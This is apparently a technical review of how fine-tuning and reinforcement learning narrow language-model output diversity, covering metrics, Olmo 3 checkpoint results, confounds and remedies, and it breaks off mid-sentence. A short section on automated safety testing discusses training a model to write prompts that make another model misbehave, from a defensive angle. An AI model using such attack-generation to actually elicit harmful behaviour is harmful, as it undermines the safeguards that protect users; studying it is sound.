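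The **Vendi score** converts the embeddings into an effective number of different outputs. It equals exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of cosine similarities among all K outputs, divided by K. The score is 1 if all the outputs are identical and K if they are all unrelated.

Very different sets of outputs can have the same Vendi score, so the score is not a count of clusters. If 12 of 16 answers are copies of one text and the other four are copies of an unrelated text, the score is 1.8. It is also 1.8 if all 16 answers differ slightly, with a similarity of 0.9 between every pair.

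**Contradiction.** A classifier can estimate the probability that one sentence implies or contradicts another. For each pair of outputs, Karouzos and colleagues subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability of implication. Their diversity score is 1 minus the average of these differences. Outputs that imply one another score near 0, logically unrelated outputs score 1, and a score above 1 indicates more contradiction than implication. The method matches sentences by position, so moving a paragraph can change the score. The score has no meaning for code.

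If two of 16 samples are correct, the unbiased estimator of pass@k gives a pass@8 of 1 − C(14, 8)/C(16, 8), or 77%. With the same 16 samples, the pass@16 estimate for each problem can only be 0% or 100%, so the average is noisy on a small test set. Drawing more than k samples reduces that noise.

**Token entropy.** Training software often logs token entropy, so it is the easiest metric to track. Like entropy over complete answers, it can fall simply because the model makes fewer mistakes. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models with six reinforcement learning algorithms each. Wrong answers had higher token entropy than correct ones in all 12 trained models. The pattern remained when they compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, although in two cases the difference could have been due to chance.

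### Counting the correct methods

The most direct way to measure diversity among correct answers is to count the methods they use. Yu and colleagues take the solutions that the verifier accepts, discard those with faulty reasoning, and group the rest by core strategy. If q is the share of solutions that use a given method, the entropy is H = −Σ q log q, summed over methods, and exp(H) is the effective number of methods.

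Suppose 16 correct answers use four methods, split 12, 2, 1 and 1. The shares are 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625.

H = 0.216 + 0.260 + 0.173 + 0.173 = 0.822, so exp(H) is about 2.3.

By this measure, the model is as varied as one that uses 2.3 methods equally often. An even split of four answers per method gives H = log 4 and exp(H) = 4. A model that went from the even split to the uneven one would keep 57% of its effective number of methods, even though all four still appear.

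The estimate is too low when there are few correct answers. If a model uses four methods equally often, a sample of four correct answers gives an average of 2.6 effective methods, and a sample of 16 gives about 3.6. A base model with four correct answers can therefore look less varied than a trained model with 16, even if training reduced the variety of methods. This is another reason to compare the same number of correct answers from each checkpoint.

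The result also depends on how finely the methods are divided. Yu and colleagues used a model to judge the reasoning and checked both its verdicts and the grouping by strategy against human judgements. Whoever does the grouping should apply the same rules to all checkpoints, ideally without knowing which checkpoint wrote which solution. Short answers avoid this problem. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares 105 models by asking for one-word answers and counting only exact matches, so differences in wording can't be mistaken for differences in content.

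### How the choice of metric can reverse a conclusion

*The Illusion of Diversity* (November 2026), a paper on RLVR, points out that ordinary entropy does not distinguish many correct strategies from many different mistakes. It proposes measuring diversity only among outputs that pass the verifier.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model uses two correct methods 25% of the time each and makes the same mistake the other 50% of the time, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. After training, it uses one correct method 40% of the time and makes six different mistakes 10% of the time each. Entropy has risen to 2.5 bits, but the model has lost one of its two correct methods.

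Similar mismatches occur in real training. GTPO, one of the six algorithms that Yu and colleagues tested, drove token entropy close to zero early on, which looks like total collapse, but the trained models kept 84% and 86% of their effective number of correct methods. All the algorithms with usable results reduced that number to some extent, and models that kept more methods tended to have higher pass@64. The link with pass@64 rests on at most six trained models of each size and a single random seed. Conversely, *Preserving Reasoning Diversity* reports that two methods designed to increase diversity raised entropy substantially without a matching improvement in reasoning.

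Qiu and colleagues found that whether model families appeared to converge depended on the metric. They sampled 15 open models, one from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026. The families became 10.0% closer over that period when measured by embeddings of whole responses, but 9.6% further apart when the same responses were compared by sentence-level matching, which better matched human judgements of meaning.

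The evidence on individual models was more consistent. Of 25 metrics of variation within a model, 22 changed significantly between 2024 and 2026, and 17 of those fell, meaning that newer models repeated themselves more in most respects. The models also differed in size and architecture, so it's unclear from this trend which part of training was responsible.

Two metrics can show a gap in the same direction but of different sizes. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), leading models' teaching materials were 66% more uniform than human ones by Self-BLEU and 27% by embedding similarity. A result is more convincing if it holds across metrics. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), repetition within models appeared with three embedding models and with a measure of wording that uses no embeddings.

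### The Olmo 3 models, stage by stage

The most detailed comparison of training stages is by Karouzos and colleagues (April 2026). They tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, which covered summarisation, code, reasoning, following instructions, fiction and questions that involve people's values. They drew 16 outputs for every prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

The checkpoints follow three routes from the same base model:

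- **Think** goes through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.
- **Instruct** starts from Think's SFT checkpoint. It goes through further SFT on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six variants with different rewards or lengths of training.

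The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think route, nearly all the loss of diversity happened while the model was imitating examples, before it received any reward for its own outputs. Reward may still have contributed indirectly, because one of the two teachers, DeepSeek R1, was trained with reinforcement learning.

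SFT can also restore diversity, as it did in Instruct. Instruct began from a checkpoint that had lost 62 points, and after SFT on broader data it was 38 points below the base model. DPO then removed much of the regained diversity. In Think, which had little diversity left by that stage, DPO made almost no difference. The effect of a training method therefore depends on the model it starts from.

Individual datasets also had large swings that don't show up in the averages. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, DPO added 21 points to Instruct's diversity and reinforcement learning then removed 37. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested subjects, Think ended with 22% of the base model's diversity.

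#### How much RL-Zero shows

The 93% figure is weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than it looks. On many of the tests, the training hardly changed the model, and a model that has changed little will keep most of its diversity. On GSM8K, for example, the base model solved 56% of the problems and the RL-Zero variants solved 50% to 61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

Accuracy did rise sharply in one case. A variant trained for longer on code succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts at HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with fewer than a fifth for the base model. Its embedding distance was slightly higher than the base model's across all outputs (0.44 versus 0.41) but lower among correct programs (0.07 versus 0.12). The base model's figure for correct programs is uncertain because it produced few of them, but the case still shows how measuring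 all outputs together can miss a loss of diversity among correct ones.

#### Stories that differ in wording but not in meaning

The Think model's short stories became more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. On the same prompts, its Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6, but its contradiction score fell only from 1.16 to 1.12, so judged by contradiction alone, the stories would seem almost as varied as before.

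Think's stories were also better than the base model's, at least as judged by GPT-4.1 mini, which picked them 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety in meaning, but its stories were picked only about half the time.

#### Removed errors and lost solutions

If training only removed mistakes, diversity among correct outputs would stay the same. Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance among all outputs and among only the correct ones, on six tasks with automatic checks. The last column below is the fall in distance among correct outputs as a share of the fall among all outputs, calculated from their published distances.

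| Task | All outputs, base to Instruct | Correct outputs, base to Instruct | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
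| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost diversity consisted of programs that did not work. On the other five tasks, most of the loss was real narrowing rather than removed errors. The paper's summary gives similar figures for the share due to real narrowing, with 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for maths and under 10% for HumanEval. It gives 38% for MBPP, but the published distances imply about 62%, so 38% is probably the share due to removed errors.

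These shares are approximate because each model's score for correct outputs covers only the problems on which it had at least two correct answers. A separate comparison of program structure supports the contrast between the two coding tasks. On MBPP, the structural distance between correct programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 in both the base model and Instruct, and fell to 0.53 in Think.

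The loss of variety also made repeated sampling less useful. On algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and a version of Think with its reasoning switched off both answered correctly about 49% of the time. Taking a majority vote among 16 answers added 15 points for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were twice as varied, but only 7 for the Think model.

#### Limits of the study

All the checkpoints come from one model family and are the same size. Karouzos and colleagues also removed Think's reasoning before measuring anything, so two answers reached by different lines of reasoning could count as the same.

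Training data and method are also partly confounded. Instruct's examples differed from Think's in their sources, format and content, and Instruct started from a model that had already lost some diversity. The paper's advice against relying on one or two teachers is reasonable, but none of its experiments changed only the number of teachers.

### Ruling out causes other than the reward

#### Fine-tuning data

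A checkpoint saved just before reward-based training shows how much variety SFT had already removed. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, compared such checkpoints for Olmo 3 and another open family, Tülu 3, including models with up to 70 billion parameters. On 100 open-ended prompts, each model's answers were already very similar to one another after SFT, and DPO and reinforcement learning made them only slightly more so. This fits the Olmo 3 results for open-ended tasks, since Instruct's large average loss of diversity during DPO came mainly from summarisation and reasoning.

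Fortier and colleagues argue that SFT mostly reveals preferences from pretraining. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including 30 metaphors that had nothing to do with time. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still tended to compare it to a river. Adding one training example that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and 48% of the metaphors still used a river. By contrast, adding one example of an already popular comparison made that comparison much more common.

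They conclude that fine-tuning data can amplify convergence but not introduce it. That claim is too strong, because in their own follow-up the model learned the implausible comparison after five to seven copies. Real datasets often repeat a phrase or an idea far more than seven times, so developers should search their SFT data for whatever the model now repeats.

#### Chat templates

Chat models usually receive a prompt inside a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, sampled five fine-tuned models with and without their templates, leaving the weights unchanged. The template lowered diversity in 41 of 45 combinations of model and task. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, embedding distance on one story-completion task was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

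*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found that language models prompted with a template mostly compared time to rivers and weavers. Without the template, they also compared it to mirrors, architects and currencies.

A developer who samples the base model with a plain prompt and the trained model with a template will therefore mix the effect of the template with that of training. Sampling every fine-tuned checkpoint in both formats, and comparing only samples in the same format, avoids this. Step 4 of the procedure also matters because removing the template may make answers worse, and Yun and colleagues' diversity scores included poor answers.

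Reasoning before answering is also part of the format. When Karouzos and colleagues switched it off in Think, diversity stayed low on most tasks, and they concluded that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights. In summarisation, however, embedding distance roughly doubled, for example from 0.16 to 0.32 for summaries of Reddit posts, while the summaries became much worse.

#### Sampling settings

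Sampling settings can differ between checkpoints unintentionally, because developers often recommend different ones for each model. The recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0, but Karouzos and colleagues used 0.6. They found that this lowered the base model's embedding distance by 11%, far less than the 62% lost during Think's SFT.

#### A gap left by pretraining

Base models may already be less varied than the text they learned from. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, gave three families of base models the first few words of passages from their training data and compared the models' continuations with the originals. For OLMo, the effective number of distinguishable continuations was 339 in the training data, 297 with ordinary sampling and 219 when the model always chose the most likely token. With ordinary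 sampling, the number was 12% lower than in the training data for OLMo and about 8% lower for the other two families. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the results may not apply to whole answers.

Training after pretraining can remove much more diversity. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on Reddit conversations, and the base models' replies were consistently more varied in both wording and meaning. Measuring the base model lets researchers separate any diversity already missing after pretraining from what later stages remove.

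#### Models that read their own output

Outputs can converge even without training. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, had three copies of a model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds with fixed weights and no set topic. The copies' vocabulary kept growing, but the meaning of what they wrote stayed close to where it started. Human discussions on the same topics ranged more widely. A single model that kept reading its own earlier output levelled off similarly.

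None of the 13 remedies tested reliably restored variety in meaning. In one model, Phi-4, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the number of distinct words 36-fold, but the conversation's distance in meaning from its starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Reinforcement learning for diversity made separate conversations less alike, but only because each broke down into different nonsense. Someone should therefore read a sample of the outputs whenever a diversity score improves. To test for the effects of training, a developer should start each sample from a prompt that contains none of the model's earlier answers.

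#### A control run

Comparing the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning can show when diversity fell, but that stage also changes the prompts and adds many updates. To isolate the reward's effect, a developer can train a second copy from the same starting checkpoint, with the same prompts, number of samples and number of updates, but with randomly assigned scores. If both copies lose the same amount of diversity, repeated training on a limited number of samples is probably the cause. If the copy trained with real scores loses more correct methods, the difference is due to which answers the reward scores highly.

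## Deciding how much loss of diversity matters

How much loss of diversity to accept depends on how many of a model's outputs someone will use and whether good answers to the request differ. A person who asks for the capital of Peru reads one answer and loses nothing if everyone else gets the same one. A team that samples 500 candidate designs and builds the best one needs those candidates to differ. Part of any measured loss may also be harmless because it consists of mistakes the model no longer makes.

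### Counting only the outputs that are good enough

Random characters are as varied as text can be, and useless. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore count variety only among acceptable outputs. If a model writes K outputs for a prompt, its effective semantic diversity is

(number of different valid outputs) / K.

Suppose two models each write 32 programs, and each model's score is the number of different things its working programs do, divided by 32. Eight of the first model's programs run, and all eight do different things, so it scores 25%. The second model has 24 programs that run, but they do only 12 different things, so it scores 37.5%. The second model repeats itself more, but its user has 12 different working programs to choose from instead of eight.

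To measure this, Shypula and colleagues turned 108 competition problems into open-ended tasks. Each task specified the input but no goal, so a model could write any function that accepted it. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned identical outputs on all the test inputs.

Models trained with reinforcement learning had much higher effective diversity than SFT models from the same family, by about 2.5 standard deviations. DPO's advantage over SFT was small enough to be due to chance. Among valid programs alone, the models trained with reinforcement learning were less diverse than the SFT models, producing more duplicates. Their effective diversity was higher overall because many more of their programs ran.

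Which comparison matters depends on how easily the user can generate and check more samples. In the example, the first model would produce about 24 valid programs if it wrote 96 instead of 32. If those were still all different, the user would have twice as many distinct programs as the second model supplies from 32. A developer with a fast automatic check may prefer the first model, while someone who will read only three suggestions should prefer the second.

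The evidence from fiction is weaker. GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality and similarity of stories written for 100 prompts, and each pair of stories scored quality × quality × (1 − similarity). In the paper's summary statistics, reinforcement learning again scores much higher than SFT. In its published scores for individual Tülu 3 models, however, reinforcement learning scored higher in only four of nine comparisons. With the 70-billion-parameter model and a plain prompt, quality rose from 68 to 92 out of 100, but effective diversity fell from 22.8 to 16.0. The gain over the base model is clearer for the 8-billion-parameter version, whose effective diversity rose from between 6 and 12, depending on the prompt, to about 19.

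### Several views in one answer

Another reason to tolerate narrowing is that one answer may now contain what used to be spread over several. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) distinguishes distributional pluralism, where a model's separate answers express different views, from Overton pluralism, where one answer presents a range of views.

Researchers compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 yes-or-no questions about contested topics, sampling five answers to each. The chat model's answers to the same question were more alike, with an average word overlap of 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base model. They were also longer, at 412 words compared with 37. GPT-4 classified most of the base model's answers as taking one side, while the chat model's answers presented both sides much more often.

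On 50 broader questions, Lake and colleagues looked for useful content that the chat model had lost. GPT-4 rated how fully a chat answer covered each of five base-model answers, and how helpful each base-model answer was. The base-model answers that the chat answer covered least were mostly unhelpful.

This is good evidence that answers can become less varied without depriving a reader of information. But the experiment covered only one small model family, and GPT-4 judged what was helpful. If GPT-4 favors familiar text, as human raters do, it may have marked down useful but unusual points. Models also don't automatically gather several views into one answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the contested questions overlapped even more, at 0.45, and averaged only 98 words.

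Some of the change occurred without further training. When the prompt included three worked examples, the base model's answers to the contested questions grew to 203 words and their overlap rose to 0.23. The comparison therefore does not isolate an effect of the reward.

A balanced answer suits someone who wants to understand a debate, but it cannot replace variety between answers when each answer has to choose one option. A short story, for example, usually has one ending. Similarly, if a researcher uses a model to simulate a population in which 60% would say yes and 40% no, answers that always present both sides would not show that split.

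### Choosing the best of many samples

Variety is useful when someone can generate many outputs and reliably recognise a good one. Suppose a model's outputs have an average quality of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. Training raises the average to 70 but reduces the standard deviation to 3. If quality follows a normal distribution and the selector always finds the best output, the expected results are as follows:

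| Samples drawn | Best output before training | Best output after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| 4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| 8 | 74.2 | 74.3 |
| 16 | 77.7 | 75.3 |

The trained model is ten points better when the user takes the first output, equal at eight samples, and worse at 16. Developers should therefore compare checkpoints at the number of samples their application will draw. Variety helps less when the selector is poor, because it may not pick the best output.

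Similar trade-offs occur in real training runs. In the overtraining study of RLVR, for example, the later epochs raised pass@1 slightly but lowered pass@256 much more, so anyone who can generate and check 256 attempts would be better off with an earlier checkpoint.

### Searching for new solutions

A search for a new proof or algorithm needs only one success, and the approach that works may be one the model rarely tries. If the model takes that approach in 1% of samples, 500 samples have a 99.3% chance of including it at least once. If training cuts the rate to 0.01%, the chance falls to 5%.

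Average accuracy on known problems would hardly change with such a loss of diversity. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can extend a model beyond its base model's range, but in either case a search is less likely to succeed when a promising approach becomes too rare to sample. Variety among failed attempts also matters during a search, because the model has not yet found the right answer and repeating the same mistake uses up the sampling budget.

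### Making training data for later models

When a model generates training data, the models trained on that data can pick up its tendencies. Olmo 3's reasoning model, for example, lost most of its diversity while learning to imitate two teacher models. Duplicate examples also waste money, because the developer pays to generate, check and train on them even though they add little.

Shypula and colleagues compared models of different sizes by dividing effective diversity by the number of parameters. By this measure, small models, down to about 500 million parameters, were often the most efficient source of distinct programs. However, the measure strongly favours small models because effective diversity cannot exceed 100%. A 70-billion-parameter model with a perfect score would tie with a 500-million-parameter model that scored 0.7%. The study also stopped at 32 programs per task, and a small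 model may run out of new ones sooner. Its validity check required only that a program run, which is a low standard for training data.

Developers can better judge how much a loss of diversity matters by measuring the total cost per distinct example that passes the quality filter they will actually use, at the dataset's intended size. They can then train a separate small model on the same amount of data from each candidate source and compare the results.

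### Automated safety testing

Developers can train one model to write test prompts that make another model misbehave. If the test writer's reward depends only on whether each test succeeds, it earns no extra reward for finding a second kind of failure once it can reliably cause the first.

Suppose a system has ten distinct weaknesses. Over 1,000 tests, one test writer succeeds 90% of the time but always exposes the same weakness, while another succeeds 30% of the time and exposes all ten. The second finds far more of what needs fixing, despite its lower success rate. The first can also create false confidence, because once the developer repairs that one weakness, that writer's success rate may fall to nearly zero with nine weaknesses still in place.

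This loss of diversity follows from the general theory of quality-only rewards. R-Zero offers a partial parallel, since its question writer repeated itself more and more despite a penalty for repetition. For safety testing, the useful measure is the number of distinct, confirmed failures, grouped by cause rather than wording. Triggering the same kind of failure repeatedly still helps to estimate how reliably it occurs, so a developer may want a narrow test writer for that purpose and a broad one to find new kinds of failure.

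### Sameness within and between models

Many everyday requests have no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) collected about 26,000 of them from real conversations with chatbots and studied 100 closely. They sampled 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models.

Answers from the same model were highly similar. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity between answers to a request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

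If models give similar answers, switching between them will restore less variety than a user might expect. Jiang and colleagues measured this overlap by taking the 50 most similar answers to each request and counting how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if the models were completely separate, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* calculates that it would be about 22 if they were indistinguishable. The result therefore indicates that the models overlap substantially but are far from uniform.

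*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* also shows that two answers can have a similarity of 0.8 without sharing an idea. Among pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still exceeded 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of all pairs did, so some convergence remains after allowing for the shared topic.

The best-known example, models' metaphors about time, also needs correcting. Jiang and colleagues described two main clusters, rivers and weavers, but when the critics labelled 2,150 of the original answers by content, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. The rest were spread over many rarer comparisons. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics the critics tested, so the loss of diversity may be smaller for other requests.

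### Reward scores for answers that people like equally

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements of each of 500 pairs of answers, then scored the same answers with six leading reward models. People often disagreed about which answer was better.

Across all 500 pairs, the reward models' preferences had an average rank correlation of 0.20 with people's. On the 300 pairs that people considered most similar in quality, it was 0.09. Agreement was also lower on the pairs that divided people most. A reward model may therefore rank two answers for reasons that people do not share, and training can turn that ranking into a strong preference.

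Some of this fall would happen with any imperfect scorer, because people judge the answers nearly equal, which leaves little variation for its scores to correlate with. Correlation also doesn't show the size of the differences in score, which determines how much training narrows the model. A developer can measure this directly by taking answers that people rate equally and dividing the typical gap between their reward scores by β. A result well above 1 suggests strong narrowing.

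### Poems and stories

A user may want only one good poem, and only someone who reads many will notice the repetition. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 open-weight models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Ministral models began 17% of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

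The models could produce a much wider range of rhymes than they usually did. Even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words. But the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes across the models, compared with 12% in a collection of published human poems. The difference is exaggerated because the human collection had only 1,442 poems, while each model wrote about 70,000. A larger collection contains more distinct pairs, so its top 1% includes more of them. The comparison is also demanding because the human poems were by published poets.

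The repetition differed by model and by form. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Haiku had the most words in common with one another, and couplets had the fewest. Someone compiling an anthology could get somewhat more varied wording by mixing models and forms, though shared words such as "light" would remain.

Olmo 3's reasoning model wrote better stories than its base model, but they were more alike in meaning. Someone who wants one story is clearly better off with the reasoning model, but a publisher that receives a thousand stories from the same model could reasonably prefer a source whose stories are less polished but have more varied plots.

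### From models to culture

Chatbots also affect which facts and arguments people encounter. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports a test of 27 models on 155 topics, with the question for each topic worded 200 ways. The researchers extracted about 70 million separate claims from the answers. Even the most varied model, GPT-5, gave at least 18.7% less varied information than a Google search.

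That finding makes the argument about gathering views into one answer less reassuring, because an answer may present both sides of a question and still draw on the same few facts every time. But the measurement compares what the two sources offer, while the researchers' warning of "knowledge collapse" is a prediction about what people will come to know. People don't read everything a search returns, and some of the extra variety on the web comes from false claims.

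The same caution applies to creative work. *Artificial Hivemind* raises the concern that repeated exposure to similar outputs could make human thought more uniform, but it measured only the outputs. It also had no human answers to the same requests. Without them, it is unclear whether the models' writing is less varied than the human writing it might replace. People might also have repeated "time is a river", which is among the oldest human metaphors.

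Experiments with human writers come closer to testing an effect on culture. Padmakumar and He (2023), as described by Shypula and colleagues, found that essays written with help from an RLHF-tuned model were less diverse than those written with help from a base model. Doshi and Hauser (2024), cited by Matthews and Hamilton, found that generative AI enhanced individual creativity but reduced the collective diversity of new work. These results show that a model's lack of diversity can carry over into what people write with it, but not that people's own ideas remain narrower afterwards.

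Few of these studies can attribute the loss of diversity to the reward. The work on open-ended requests, poems and chatbot knowledge tested finished models, whose sameness could also come from pretraining or SFT. Padmakumar and He's comparison links the loss to training after pretraining, but not to a particular stage of it. Shypula and colleagues come closer because they compared SFT models with preference-trained models from the same family. Kirk and colleagues provide the strongest evidence, having measured the same model before and after reinforcement learning, but only for summarisation. A developer who finds repetition in a finished model should therefore look for the stage that introduced it before changing the reward.

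| Use | Diversity needed | Sign of harm |
|---|---|---|
| One factual or technical answer | Little, if the answer is correct | Accuracy falls on unfamiliar questions |
| Best of many samples | Different good outputs for one prompt | Extra samples stop improving the result |
| Search for new solutions | Different approaches, including rare ones | New attempts repeat old failures |
| Training data | Distinct valid examples across the dataset | Cost per new example rises sharply |
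| Creative writing | Different ideas, plots and styles | Readers of many outputs notice repetition |
| Explaining a contested question | Several views and varied facts in one answer | The same views or facts are always missing |
| Simulating a population | Views in realistic proportions | Minority answers disappear |
| Automated safety testing | Different causes of failure | Successes rise but new failures do not |

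## Changing the reward or the training objective to preserve diversity

When a loss of diversity matters, developers can change the reward or the training objective. KL penalties, entropy bonuses and clipping rules act on every output, whether or not it is correct. Other methods increase the reward for rare correct answers, score several samples together, or reward an output for differing from the others.

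The earlier three-answer example is useful for testing these methods. A model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% and wrong answer C 60%. With an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, the odds of A over B stay at 3 to 1 at best, and limited sampling and gradient steps tend to raise them.

### Restraining the whole distribution

#### Entropy bonuses

Unlike a KL penalty, an entropy bonus favours an even spread. If the bonus has weight η and the KL penalty has weight β, the optimum is

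π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β + η)) exp(r(y)/(β + η)).

With η = β, the odds of A over B fall from 3 to √3, or about 1.7. With an entropy bonus and no KL penalty, the odds become even. But GX-Chen and colleagues point out that small differences in reward can still dominate, as they can with a KL penalty, because the difference is divided by a small number in both cases.

An entropy bonus also flattens the distribution over wrong answers, and how much harm that does depends on the task. Gai and colleagues found that adding the bonus to GRPO helped on Countdown and hurt on MATH-500, while rewarding low entropy had the opposite effects. They then counted the correct solutions per problem in four tasks.

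| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of the bonus on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Maths | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The number of correct solutions might change the bonus's effect on accuracy. Suppose the bonus takes the square root of every probability and rescales. If a problem has one correct solution with a probability of 50% and 50 different mistakes at 1% each, accuracy falls from 50% to 12%. If it has 50 correct solutions at 1% each and one mistake at 50%, accuracy rises from 50% to 88%. The reward favours correct answers in both cases, but in the first it has to counteract the flattening.

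Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in more than their number of solutions. But a developer can estimate how many solutions a task has with little effort before trying a bonus.

#### Raising the clipping limit

DAPO raises GRPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 without changing the lower one, which lets the probability of rare tokens increase more in each batch. A token whose probability starts at 1% and rises by the maximum in every batch would need about 16 batches to reach 50%, compared with 22 under the usual limit.

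In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries, using DAPO as a baseline. On the benchmark they trained for, DAPO's pass@16 was 69.0%, slightly above GRPO's 67.7% but well below the starting model's 75.0%. DAPO's higher limit can also destabilise training. When they trained the same model on maths with a limit of 1.28, the run crashed, and they went back to 1.2.

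#### Other divergences

Their own method replaces the usual KL penalty with a rehearsal of what the model could already do:

1. Sample eight answers to each training problem from the starting model.
2. Set aside the problems that it nearly always solves (at least six times out of eight for Llama), and store correct answers to them.
3. On the other problems, train on the reward with no penalty.
4. On the problems set aside, ignore the reward and penalise the model for moving away from the stored answers.

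One version uses the forward KL divergence, the average of log[π_ref(y)/π(y)] over the reference model's outputs. Training can change only π(y), so minimising this penalty amounts to SFT on the stored answers. The other version uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, the average of

½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)], where u = π(y)/π_ref(y).

If a stored answer becomes extremely unlikely, its forward KL penalty grows without limit, whereas its JS penalty levels off at about 0.35.

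The table shows results on Bird, the benchmark used for training, and on Spider, which covers other databases.

| | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Usual (reverse) KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
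| JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| JS, rehearsing every problem | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% |

Both new versions beat GRPO in every column. Only the last row has a higher pass@16 on Bird than the starting model, and its greedy accuracy is below GRPO's. Li, Zhou and colleagues explain that when a model has solved a problem only once in eight attempts, it can satisfy both the reward and the penalty by copying that one answer.

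The divergence helped preserve diversity. Raising its weight from 0.01 to 0.2 in the JS version increased pass@16 on Bird from 68.1% to 72.4%. Setting easy problems aside might have preserved diversity even without the divergence, since it stops the model from overtraining on them.

Rehearsal also protected unrelated skills. After training on database queries, the model's average pass@k on six maths benchmarks was 52.4% with GRPO, 48.5% with the usual KL penalty and 61.0% with forward KL. The starting model's average was close to the last of these, at 60.4%.

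Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to the direction of the divergence, because forward KL penalises a model for dropping anything the reference model does often. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that direction matters less than the penalty's strength and the differences in reward, because a flexible model can match a varied target under either direction. The experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because the forward version also rehearses stored correct answers, which an ordinary KL penalty does not. In theory, rehearsal can stop B from disappearing but cannot make it as common as A.

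Wang, Li and colleagues (*Anchored Policy Optimization*, 2026) argue that a KL penalty resists the model's growing confidence even when the model is right. After a wrong answer only, their method lowers the probability of each token in that answer and raises the combined probability of the reference model's other top choices at that point, usually drawn from its top eight. They report pass@1 up to 6% higher than with KL-based baselines, and a recovery of 1.5% to 3.3% in pass@k.

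The recovery is limited because the push on each alternative token is proportional to its current probability. A token that training has almost eliminated gets almost no push, so the method works better for preventing a loss of diversity than for reversing one.

### Giving rare correct answers more reward

#### Mode anchoring

MARA, the remedy from GX-Chen and colleagues, changes the rewards just enough to cancel the reference model's preferences among good outputs. It picks an anchor z, the good output with the highest reference probability, and gives every output that scores at least a threshold τ the reward

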